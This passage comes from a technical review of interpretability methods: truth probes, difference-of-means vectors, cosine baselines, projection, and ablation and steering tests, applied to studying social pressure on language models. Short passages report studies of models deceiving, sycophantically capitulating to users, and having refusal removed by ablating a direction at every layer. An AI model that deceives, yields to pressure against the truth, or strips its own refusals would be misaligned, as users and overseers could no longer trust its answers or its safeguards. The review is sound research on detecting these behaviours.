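However, the formula has no term for truth. A probe would also have zero loss if it gave 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every statement that expresses a left-wing view, and did the reverse for all other statements. Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that an unsupervised search like this one finds whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge.

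Methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy examples, can pick up a more prominent concept than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several of these methods on a dataset of political claims. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, the predictions of all but one method matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. A method can also fail because the intended concept isn't prominent at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and its unsupervised method did no better than guessing. An unsupervised search for "social force" could fail in either way.

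Labeled data partly solves the problem of telling whether a score tracks knowledge or something correlated with it. Marks and Tegmark's datasets consist of simple statements built from fixed templates, so the wording reveals little about a statement's label. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this with a text-only classifier, which performed close to chance on most of the datasets.

The same check is less reassuring about transfer between datasets. A text classifier trained on claims that one number is larger than another had an accuracy of 0.00 on claims that one number is smaller. It had presumably learned which numbers come first in true statements, and this pattern is reversed in the second dataset. Marks and Tegmark's probe scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's result is about what we would expect if the probe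 had learned the same pattern. The larger model's result is far above the text classifier's but only slightly above chance.

### Negation

In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier truth classifier on negated statements and reported that it failed. The reason is clearer in Klein's notation, where T is 1 if a statement is true and N is 1 if the city it mentions is in the country it mentions.

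| Statement | T | N |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France. | 0 | 1 |

In a training set without "not", N and T are identical, so a probe could fit the labels by learning either one. A probe that learns N will have an AUROC of 1 on statements without "not" and 0 on statements with it.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation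 accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. The two were equal at layer 12, and the direction that doesn't reverse dominated in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues suggest that the early probes pick up surface features. But an AUROC near 0 requires almost as much information as one near 1, because a probe can't be wrong so consistently without distinguishing correct city-country pairs from incorrect ones. The early layers seem to contain geographical knowledge that the model hasn't yet combined with the word "not". Whether a probe for this information measures knowledge depends on the definition, but it clearly doesn't measure truth.

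Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that a truth probe's failure to generalize is due to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, so the probes weren't creating a truth direction by themselves.

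Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar. They also used only one layer per model, which for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions evenly balanced at that layer, so a deeper layer might have given a better result. More capable models may represent truth more consistently, but the experiment doesn't separate that explanation from the choice of layer.

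Including negated statements in the training data is an easy way to break the link between N and T, but researchers still need to test other changes. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic, and for counting how many listed cities are in a given country, emerge only in later layers.

### Wording and kinds of truth

A truth score should stay the same if a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty" direction in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 with the original wording but between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, even when the rewording only replaced individual words with synonyms. This drop is hard to explain if the direction represents honesty.

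A probe can fail on new wording because it relied on the old wording, or because the model represents the reworded statement less clearly. Refitting the probe on the new wording helps to tell these apart. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, changed the word order, or translated them into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on each altered set. The AUROC still fell as the text became more unusual, including on questions the model had answered correctly, so a fixed direction that suited only the original wording can't fully explain the fall. Typos may also destroy some of the information, for instance by making a name unrecognisable, so part of the fall may not reflect how the model stores facts.

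Probes transfer unevenly between kinds of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe worked well on the other four types, but none detected sycophantic lying. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. In base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, the probes trained on a single type transferred to sycophancy much better. A knowledge probe validated on plain statements is therefore likely to fail when an experimenter uses it to study social pressure.

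### Statements that are neither true nor false

Truth probes usually have two labels, so they must classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a third label, "neither", to test the effects of this restriction in 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and about half were negated.

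Researchers let probes trained on two labels, true and false, abstain by adding conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide which labels are compatible with a score. If this didn't leave exactly one label, they counted the answer as "neither". The probes still often confidently labelled "neither" statements as true or false. Probes trained with all three labels did much better, and a version that searched every token instead of only the last transferred best between subjects. Steering with that version's "true" direction also changed the probability of the correct completion, relative to a random one, more than steering with a difference-of-means vector did (0.44 compared with 0.16 standard deviations).

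A high score from a two-label probe doesn't show that the model has any knowledge of the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's stronger conclusion, that models represent a third state of not knowing, is less secure. All their "neither" statements contain invented names, while the true and false ones contain real names, so a probe could succeed by recognising unfamiliar strings of letters without detecting a lack of knowledge. Statements about real but obscure towns would make a better test.

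They also conclude that truth and falsehood aren't opposites, because the cosine between the "true" and "false" directions was well above −1. This could be a consequence of how they fitted the probes, each of which separates one class from the other two. Suppose the average activations were (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 1) for those that are neither. Truth and falsehood are exact opposites here, but the widest-margin direction that separates true statements from both other groups is (1, −1), and the one for false statements is (−1, −1), so their cosine is 0. The result shows that "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false ones, but not that truth and falsehood are asymmetric.

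### The answer the model prefers

The hardest variable to separate from truth is which answer the model favors, because good models usually favor true answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if every training example comes from a model that answers truthfully, the labels can't distinguish the correct answer from the model's output. In its experiments, probes trained this way tracked the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers they reversed when the model was deceiving.

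Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that probes and steering vectors for correctness, safety and social bias mostly reflect this preference. They define an answer's mass as the total probability of every continuation that gives that answer. If a model can reach 42 by several chains of reasoning, the mass of 42 is the sum of their probabilities. They estimate mass by sampling many responses and counting how often each answer appears or, for multiple-choice questions, by averaging the model's logits over different orders of the options.

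They predict that after the model has processed an answer, its activation should reveal the answer's mass compared with other answers to the same question. They also predict that before the model answers, its activation should reveal how concentrated the masses are, measured by the sum of their squares. A model that gives Canberra 0.55, Sydney 0.40 and everything else 0.05 has a concentration of 0.47, while one that gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has a concentration of 0.82. On four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, linear probes correctly ranked pairs of unseen questions by concentration 63–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

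The more important experiments separate mass from correctness. Yu and colleagues trained probes to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, and varied only the questions.

- With *aligned* training, the correct answer had more mass than the wrong one.
- With *conflicting* training, the correct answer had less mass.
- With *wrong-answers-only* training, both answers were wrong, and the probe learned to prefer the one with more mass.

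The aligned and conflicting probes were tested on science questions (ARC-Challenge), questions about social bias (BBQ) and safety questions (SafetyBench). The baseline picked the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the aligned probes did better than this baseline and the conflicting probes did worse, although both used the same definition of a correct answer.

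One experiment used 128 responses per question from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems (GSM8K). In the aligned pairs, the correct answer appeared 108 times on average and the wrong one once. In the conflicting pairs, the correct answer appeared 26 times and the wrong one 102 times. The aligned probe chose a correct response on 78.72% of 188 new questions, and the conflicting probe did so on 70.74%.

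The wrong-answers-only probes never saw a correct answer in training, but they often picked one out in the test.

| Model | Science: baseline | Science: wrong-answers-only probe | Safety: baseline | Safety: wrong-answers-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

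Steering followed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues built a vector by averaging the difference between correct and wrong answers in Gemma-3-4B, using only questions where the model already gave the correct answer more probability. They then added the vector while the model scored new answers, and it increased the probability of whichever answer was already ahead more than that of the other, even when the leading answer was wrong. Because the correct answer was also the preferred one in every question used to build the vector, the vector may simply strengthen the model's existing preference.

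### Do correctness probes read only preference?

The results show that a model's preference between answers is linearly readable and often enough to identify the correct one, but not that every correctness probe reads only preference. Probability mass predicts the label perfectly in both the aligned and the conflicting condition, and Klein's experiments show that probes pick up a nuisance variable in proportion to its correlation with the target, even when the two are conceptually unrelated. The informative test would be a condition where mass and correctness are uncorrelated.

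Such a dataset is easy to build. If a model gives the correct answer the highest probability on 800 of 1,000 questions, a researcher can keep the 200 it gets wrong and draw 200 of the others at random. Pairing each correct answer with the most probable wrong answer gives 400 pairs in which the more probable answer is correct exactly half the time. If a probe trained on these pairs still picks the correct answer on new questions where a wrong answer is more probable, it is tracking something other than probability. Ordinary training data is much closer to the aligned condition, and gets closer as models make fewer mistakes.

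Some results already suggest that the probes track more than the model's preference. A probe that had simply learned to reverse that preference should do very badly on the maths problems, but the conflicting probe was right 71% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because on questions where most of the 128 responses are correct, even a random choice will usually be right. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found is stronger evidence. Their probe ranked first some correct answers that the model never produced. Those answers must have had very low probability, and a probe that tracked only probability would have ranked them near the bottom.

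Plausibility could also explain the wrong-answers-only result. Wrong answers to which the model assigns more probability are probably more plausible or relevant to the question, and so are correct answers. A probe for plausibility would then do well in both training and testing without reading the model's output probabilities.

Even if Yu and colleagues are right about most correctness probes, those probes could still measure knowledge, because one reasonable definition of knowledge is the model's preference when it isn't under pressure. Under that definition, these probes are meant to measure answer mass, and truth is a variable to control for.

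This definition causes a problem for experiments on social pressure, because mass depends on the whole prompt. In the earlier example, a user's remark lowered the probability of Canberra from 0.55 to 0.33. The score of a probe that tracks the current mass would also fall after the remark, so it couldn't support a claim that the model's knowledge stayed the same while pressure overcame it. The researcher would need a score that still reflects the original 0.55, because a score for "Canberra" that falls along with the output measures the model's current answer.

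## Adding, subtracting and comparing vectors

Subtraction looks like a way to separate pressure from knowledge without relying on a probe. A researcher computes a difference-of-means vector from pressured and neutral prompts, treats it as the pressure itself, and compares it with other vectors. Four inferences are common in this kind of work. The table gives the result to expect from each when there is nothing to find. (Null values given without a source, here and below, are own calculations.)

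| Operation | What researchers take it to show | Result to expect if nothing is there |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting one average from another | The difference isolates a concept | A vector of noise, which still has a direction |
| Finding a high cosine | The two vectors share a mechanism | About 0.5 if both vectors use the same baseline |
| Finding a low cosine | The two concepts are independent | About 0, as for almost any two random directions |
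| Adding two vectors | The model combines the concepts by addition | A cosine of about 0.58 between the predicted and the actual result |

The difference between the mean activations of two groups of prompts is almost never zero, even when both groups are random draws from the same pool. In that case, the squared length of the difference-of-means vector averages tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the group sizes and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations. With 100 prompts in each group, the vector is about 14% as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average, but rescaling it to unit length removes this information.

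### Word analogies

The best-known example of vector arithmetic is king − man + woman ≈ queen. According to *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), cognitive scientists had already proposed that analogies work like parallelograms. The word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013 revived the idea. To complete "a is to a* as b is to ?", a program computes a* − a + b and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

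Most studies exclude a, a* and b as possible answers. When Linzen (2016) removed this restriction in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%. The literal answer to king − man + woman would usually be "king", because the offset a* − a is often so short that the result stays close to b. Once the program excludes b, it may find the right answer simply because that word is b's nearest neighbour.

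Linzen compared the standard method, which adds the offset between one pair of words to a third word, b, with baselines that ignore or reverse the offset. On plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was correct 45% of the time. Over all 14 types of analogy, the standard method scored 60% on one set of word vectors, while the nearest neighbour of b scored 24%. The offset therefore carries information, but much less for some relations than the standard score suggests. If the offset is consistent, reversing the analogy should make no difference, but it lowered accuracy on American cities and their states from 69% to 17%.

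The same baseline applies to prompts. If adding a pressure vector to a neutral activation gives a result near the pressured activation, the neutral activation may already have been just as near.

### Arithmetic inside a language model

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested word analogies on the activations of Llama-2-7b. They put each word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", saved the activation at the word's last token, and checked whether, for example, Athens − Greece + China was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. Accuracy was 47% on the raw activations and 80% on the transformed activations.

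The transformation uses attention heads that copy the meanings of earlier words. For an activation x, each head would add OVx to the residual stream, where V and O are the head's value and output matrices. Feucht and colleagues summed the OV matrices of 80 such heads and multiplied every activation by the sum. On capital cities, the arithmetic then did as well as the model did after five worked examples. Summing the matrices of all the heads was less effective on most tasks. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

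These results suggest that the activations contain the parallelogram along with a lot of unrelated information, which also affects the cosine between raw activations. They don't show that the model solves analogies by subtraction. The wrong answers were often one of the input words, as in Linzen's experiments. Some relations, such as opposites, can't form parallelograms at all, because possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible.

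Merullo and colleagues come closer to showing that a model adds vectors, because they traced the vector that changes "Poland" into "Warsaw" to a component of GPT-2 Medium. They converted the residual stream into a next-word prediction after each layer. At layer 18, the top prediction was "Poland". Layer 19's feedforward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) then added its output to the residual stream, and the top prediction became "Warsaw". The model performs this addition itself, whereas the parallelogram is a researcher's description of the model's activations.

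To apply the vector to other words, they substituted it for the feedforward outputs in layers 18 to 23. Vectors found in the same way made the capitalised form of a word the top prediction 53.5% of the time, but the past tense of a verb only 7.8% of the time. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations. When the answer was already in the prompt, removing feedforward layers did comparatively little harm. A user who suggests an answer puts it in the prompt, so these experiments offer little support for the idea that social pressure works by adding a vector.

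### Two vectors with the same baseline

Suppose a researcher averages the activations on prompts that cite an authority (a), prompts that cite a group (b) and neutral prompts (n), and then compares a − n with b − n. If neither cue has any effect, each average is the same point μ plus its own noise: a = μ + εₐ, b = μ + ε_b and n = μ + εₙ. Let the noise vectors be independent, with mean zero and an average squared length of σ². Then

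(a − n)·(b − n) = (εₐ − εₙ)·(ε_b − εₙ)

The dot product of two different noise vectors averages zero, so only |εₙ|² remains, which averages σ². The squared length of each difference averages 2σ². The cosine is therefore about σ²/(2σ²) = 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees. (Dividing one average by the other is accurate when the noise is spread over many dimensions.) The points a, b and n are about equally far apart, so they form a roughly equilateral triangle.

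An acute angle between two "pressure" vectors is therefore not evidence of a common cause. A small baseline sample raises the expected cosine further, to 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) with 200 prompts for each cue and only 50 neutral ones. If all three samples are the same size, enlarging them equally shortens both vectors but leaves the expected cosine at 0.5.

With hundreds of prompts, sampling noise may be too small to matter, but the choice of wording affects the cosine in the same way. If each condition uses a single wording, and each wording shifts the activation by a similar amount in its own direction, the cosine is again about 0.5. Adding questions doesn't shrink these shifts, so the vectors will be long and easy to reproduce. Noël's framing experiments suggest that such shifts are large.

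Clinical trials have the same weakness when several treatments share a control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* warns that if every treatment seems to help the same subgroup of patients, chance variation in the control group is a more likely explanation than the treatments.

Drawing separate neutral samples, n₁ and n₂, with different wordings fixes this. The vectors a − n₁ and b − n₂ then have no noise in common, and their expected cosine is 0 if the cues have no effect. Separate samples don't remove a real difference that both kinds of prompt share. If the authority and group prompts each contain an extra sentence that shifts the activation by δ, the expected cosine is |δ|²/(|δ|² + 2σ²), which approaches 1 as the samples grow, even if pressure contributes nothing. To remove δ, the neutral prompts need an extra sentence too.

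In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) similarly split the data in a study of the speech model Moshi. When Kuli computed emotion directions from separate halves of the ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared. Kuli attributes that third to the speakers' voices, but the split also separated the neutral recordings, so noise in a shared baseline may have contributed to it.

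The split also gives a practical maximum for comparing cosines between emotions. The "angry" direction from one half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with "angry" from the other half, and 0.60 with "surprise". By this standard, the two emotions have almost the same direction. Yet a linear probe at the same layer distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech with 68% accuracy, where chance is 33%. A high cosine between average vectors therefore doesn't mean that the model represents two things identically. It also doesn't show that the vectors affect the output. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) measured cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors for different cues in a model where steering had no effect.

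### Shared terms in a correlation

The same is true of ordinary numbers. If A, B and C are independent and each has variance σ², then A − B and C − B each have variance 2σ². Their covariance is Var(B) = σ², so their correlation is 0.5.

Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, derive the general formula and demonstrate it on gene-expression data. In one version of the data, subtracting the same randomly chosen gene from both genes in random pairs raised their average correlation from 0.01 to 0.58. In simulations, larger samples made the estimate more precise but did not reduce its bias, and rank correlations had the same bias.

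A researcher might score each question with no suggestion, with an authority's suggestion and with a group's suggestion. The two changes in score might then correlate at 0.5 across questions. Noise alone would produce this correlation, because both changes subtract the same no-suggestion score. Correlating a change with its starting value is even riskier, because A − B and B correlate at −σ²/(√2σ × σ) = −0.71 when A and B are independent with equal variance σ². If "knowledge" is the score without pressure and "social force" is the drop from that score, noise will make the two appear strongly related.

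The fix is again to measure the baseline twice and use a different measurement in each place. This removes measurement error but leaves any real variation between questions that enters both quantities. Fukutani and colleagues also recommend partial correlation, which holds the shared term constant. In their simulations, this method brought the correlation back to about zero, but they caution that it depends on measuring the shared term reliably.

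### What counts as a small cosine

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is because, if the first direction lies along an axis, the cosine is one entry of the second direction's unit vector, whose squared entries add up to 1 and so average 1/d each. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the standard deviation is about 0.017. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) treats any cosine over 2/√d as above the baseline, which would be 0.033 here.

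By this standard, a cosine of 0.15 is nine standard deviations from chance, so the two vectors are related. They are still far from the same, because the angle between them is 81 degrees and the component of one along the other accounts for only about 2% of the first's squared length.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes large cosines more likely by chance. For independent noise vectors with covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly √tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ). If one direction accounts for 10% of the variance and the other 3,583 share the rest equally, the standard deviation is 0.10, so a cosine of 0.15 is unremarkable.

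Activations usually lie to one side of the origin, which raises the cosines between raw averages. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the activations of the small model Pythia-160m into clusters and found that the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after subtracting the overall mean. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out that this correction has no effect on difference vectors, because any constant has already cancelled. It therefore can't correct them for the uneven spread.

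The safest way to build a null distribution is to permute the labels, as for a probe, keeping prompts that share a wording together, and recompute the cosine each time. This preserves the uneven spread and any shared baseline, so the shuffled cosines may well centre on 0.5 instead of 0.

### The choice of inner product

The cosine between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Researchers nearly always use the ordinary dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training gives no reason to prefer the dot product at the last layer. There, a word's logit is the dot product of the activation and that word's output vector. Multiplying the first entry of every activation by 3 and dividing the first entry of every output vector by 3 leaves every logit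 unchanged. But the activation directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles. Their inner product rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions. With this inner product, most pairs of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly at right angles, and the larger inner products were mainly between related concepts.

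*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this rescaling makes almost everything orthogonal. The same pattern appeared for categories made of random words, for joy and sadness (which one would expect to point in opposite directions), and for output vectors that had never been trained. The larger cosines between related concepts may also be misleading. French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both subtract French words, so any French words they share would make their cosine positive.

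The argument from training covers only the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the problem depends on where a researcher reads the activation. Inside an attention head, the vectors that determine where the head attends can be stretched without changing the model's output, so cosines between them depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model happens to have. This stretching doesn't change the residual stream, so the objection doesn't apply to cosines there.

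Yao and colleagues also distinguish difference vectors from probe weights. The two change in opposite ways when activations are rescaled. If both are (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Tripling the first entry of every activation changes the difference vector to (3, 1) and the equivalent probe to (1/3, 1), which lowers their cosine to 0.6. Standardising each entry before fitting a probe also rescales the activations, so anyone comparing a probe with a difference vector has to state which scale each one uses.

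### Orthogonality and independence

A linear probe can read two concepts separately even when their vectors are not perpendicular. In an example from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", because its weight vector is perpendicular to the "happy" vector.

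Conversely, orthogonal vectors can interact in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear. Suppose a cue from an authority adds (1, 0) to the activation, a cue from a group adds (0, 1), and a unit in the next layer outputs max(0, x + y − 1) for an activation (x, y). The unit outputs 0 if only one cue is present and 1 if both are, so it responds to either cue only when the other is present.

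Averaging can also hide an effect. If an authority recommends option A in half of the questions and option B in the other half, the cue may push the activation towards whichever option is recommended. The shifts towards A and B cancel in the mean vector, which could then be orthogonal to the direction that determines the answer, even if the model follows the authority every time.

Braun checks for this kind of disagreement by averaging the cosine between each prompt's own difference and the mean vector. Because each difference is part of the mean, this average is above zero even when the differences are unrelated. For N unrelated differences of equal length, it is 1/√N, or 0.25 for 16 pairs. Park and colleagues avoid this problem in a similar comparison by leaving each pair out of the mean they compare it with.

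### Testing addition

If the effects of an authority and a group add, prompts with both cues should have an average activation c that satisfies c − n = (a − n) + (b − n). This rearranges to c − a − b + n = 0, the same equation as the king and queen parallelogram.

A high cosine between c − n and a + b − 2n is weak support for additivity. If the four averages differ only by independent noise with mean squared length σ², the dot product of these two vectors averages 2σ² and their squared lengths average 2σ² and 6σ², so the expected cosine is 2/√12, or about 0.58. It is more informative to report the length of c − a − b + n, which measures the interaction between the cues, next to the length of c − n. Noise alone gives the interaction an average squared length of 4σ².

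A small interaction shows that the activations at one layer are roughly additive. The output could still depend on them non-additively, as it does in the max(0, x + y − 1) unit. Being able to write an activation as a sum is not evidence of additivity, because any vector equals any other vector plus a remainder.

### Projecting out a vector

Researchers use the ablation formula to remove a concept with direction u from another concept's vector b, which leaves b − (b·u)u. The formula ensures only that this remainder is at right angles to u, although researchers often describe it as a pure version of b's concept.

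For example, let the first entry of a vector stand for pressure and the second for prompt length. Suppose the authority vector is (1, 1), the group vector is (1, 2), and the researcher projects out the group vector to find what is specific to authority. The remainder is (1, 1) − 0.6 × (1, 2) = (0.4, −0.2), which contains nothing specific to authority. The pressure entry has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and the length entry is now negative, so longer prompts lower the score.

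Projection can also make similar vectors point in opposing directions. In Kuli's study, removing the main direction that the emotions shared changed the cosine between "angry" and "happy" from +0.69 to −0.56. If three vectors have equal lengths and equal cosines with each other, removing the direction of their average leaves three remainders that add up to zero, and any two of these have a cosine of exactly −0.5. "Angry", "happy" and "surprise" were roughly in this position, so the negative cosine doesn't show that anger and happiness are opposites. The shared direction also seems to be part of anger, because steering with the "angry" remainder produced almost no angry speech.

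### Two-dimensional plots

Papers often illustrate these comparisons with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it. A plot of the first two components omits the rest, so vectors can look far more aligned than they are. Suppose two vectors each have 10% of their squared length in the plotted plane, where they point the same way, and are at right angles in the remaining dimensions. The angle between them is 0 degrees in the plot but about 84 degrees in the full space, a cosine of 0.1.

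Two random directions in a plane are also within 30 degrees of each other one time in six, while in 3,584 dimensions this almost never happens.

The share of variance that a plot explains can mislead as well. Four group averages vary along at most three dimensions, so the top two components explain at least two thirds of the variance between them, even if the averages differ only by noise. A reader can judge such a plot only if the paper also gives the cosines in the full space and the share of each vector's squared length that lies in the plane.

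## Testing whether the model uses the direction

To find out whether a model's output depends on a direction, a researcher has to change the activations along that direction while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. The direction's cosines, projections and plots can't show this dependence.

### Why decodable information may go unused

Later layers use only part of what an activation contains. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, that both vary with the same label, but y is less noisy. If the next layer computes the output from x alone, a probe will still rely mostly on y, because y predicts the label better. Changing y then has no effect on the output, even though the probe is accurate and the model does use the labelled property, which it gets from x.

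In *When and How Long?* (2026), models worked out the time between two dates. A linear probe recovered the day of the year from their activations, but ablating the probe's direction had no effect on their answers. The paper also used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace (a set of directions) where interventions change the output as a hypothesis predicts. Ablating the four-dimensional subspace the search found at the same layer destroyed the models' performance. The angle between this subspace and the probe's subspace was indistinguishable from the angle between two random subspaces.

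Two papers from 2021 demonstrated the problem. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used probes for a property that never varied in the model's training data. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations by fitting a probe, projecting out its direction, fitting another probe to what remained, and so on. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they compared the loss in performance with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

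In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of grammar probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical near-copy. Scores on the best-known probe explained about 5% of the variation in this measure, which was not statistically significant, and another probe's scores explained none. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "herself" with their nouns showed a significant correlation between probe scores and model performance. A control probe for word meaning also correlated with part of that test, so grammar may not explain the result.

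The comparison between models is weak evidence that they use the direction. According to the published regression, a model with a 10-point higher probe score could plausibly have grammatical accuracy anywhere from 0.4 points lower to 3 points higher. Even if every model used the direction, other differences could determine which model performed best. Results for individual sentences are more informative. Finding the relevant grammatical link with the probe and preferring the correct sentence with the model either both succeeded or both failed in only 40–60% of cases.

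Directions that a probe can decode often affect the output. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, probes predicted a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering along their directions flipped more than half of the answers. *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (2025) found that concepts become easier to steer during training as they become easier to separate. But a concept can become separable long before it can be steered. In the Pythia models that *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps. Steering had a detectable effect in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, and chance alone would produce two or three.

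### Three interventions

In the earlier example, a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. We write h for the activation on this prompt, h′ for the activation on a second prompt, and u for a unit vector that supposedly represents social pressure. The outcome is the log-odds of Sydney over Canberra.

| Intervention | New activation | Prediction if the model uses u | Result that counts against use |
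|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h·u)u | Sydney loses most of what the user's remark gave it | No change, although a new probe can no longer recover the pressure label |
| Steering | h + αu | The log-odds rise steadily with α, and fall when α is negative | No effect at any layer or strength that leaves the text fluent |
| Swapping | h + ((h′ − h)·u)u | A neutral prompt gets the pressured prompt's answer, and vice versa | No change, or as much change when both prompts are neutral |

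If ablating a direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, this suggests that the model doesn't use the concept only if the ablation removed the concept. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ablated the directions that distinguish the language of a maths problem. The original probe's accuracy fell nearly to the level of a probe with permuted labels, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations was still almost perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* similarly found that a probe could fully recover the truth label after one direction was removed. The model may also be able to use the information that remains after an ablation.

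Ablating a direction at one layer may not remove it, because later layers can write it back into the residual stream. Earlier work on refusal therefore ablated a difference-of-means vector at every layer, which stopped models from refusing requests. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies the same method to models that give in to users, and finds that the models depend on the capitulation direction where it is strongly validated.

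Ablation sets the component along u to zero, which may be an abnormal value. If neutral prompts average 5 and pressured prompts average 7, zero is far outside the usual range for both, and the output could change for that reason alone. Setting the component to the neutral average of 5 is a better test of the effect of pressure.

Ablation can also refute the claim that a direction causes a model's errors, if removing the direction makes the predictions worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a small model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance on sentences that repeat a name. A direction for "this name has appeared before" was linearly decodable and looked like the cause of the errors, but the more of it the researchers subtracted, the worse the predictions became.

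A single steering failure is weak evidence, because the strength or the layer may be wrong. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tried seven strengths from −2 to 2 on a small Qwen3 model, then extended the range to ±5. It used both probe weights and difference-of-means vectors for a grammatical distinction, and neither had the predicted effect. As a check against mistakes in the code, it confirmed that steering with a strength of 0 reproduced the original scores exactly. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that models handling text, images and sound were easiest to steer at earlier layers than those where probes did best. The information is clearest in those later layers, but the model has less computation left to act on it.

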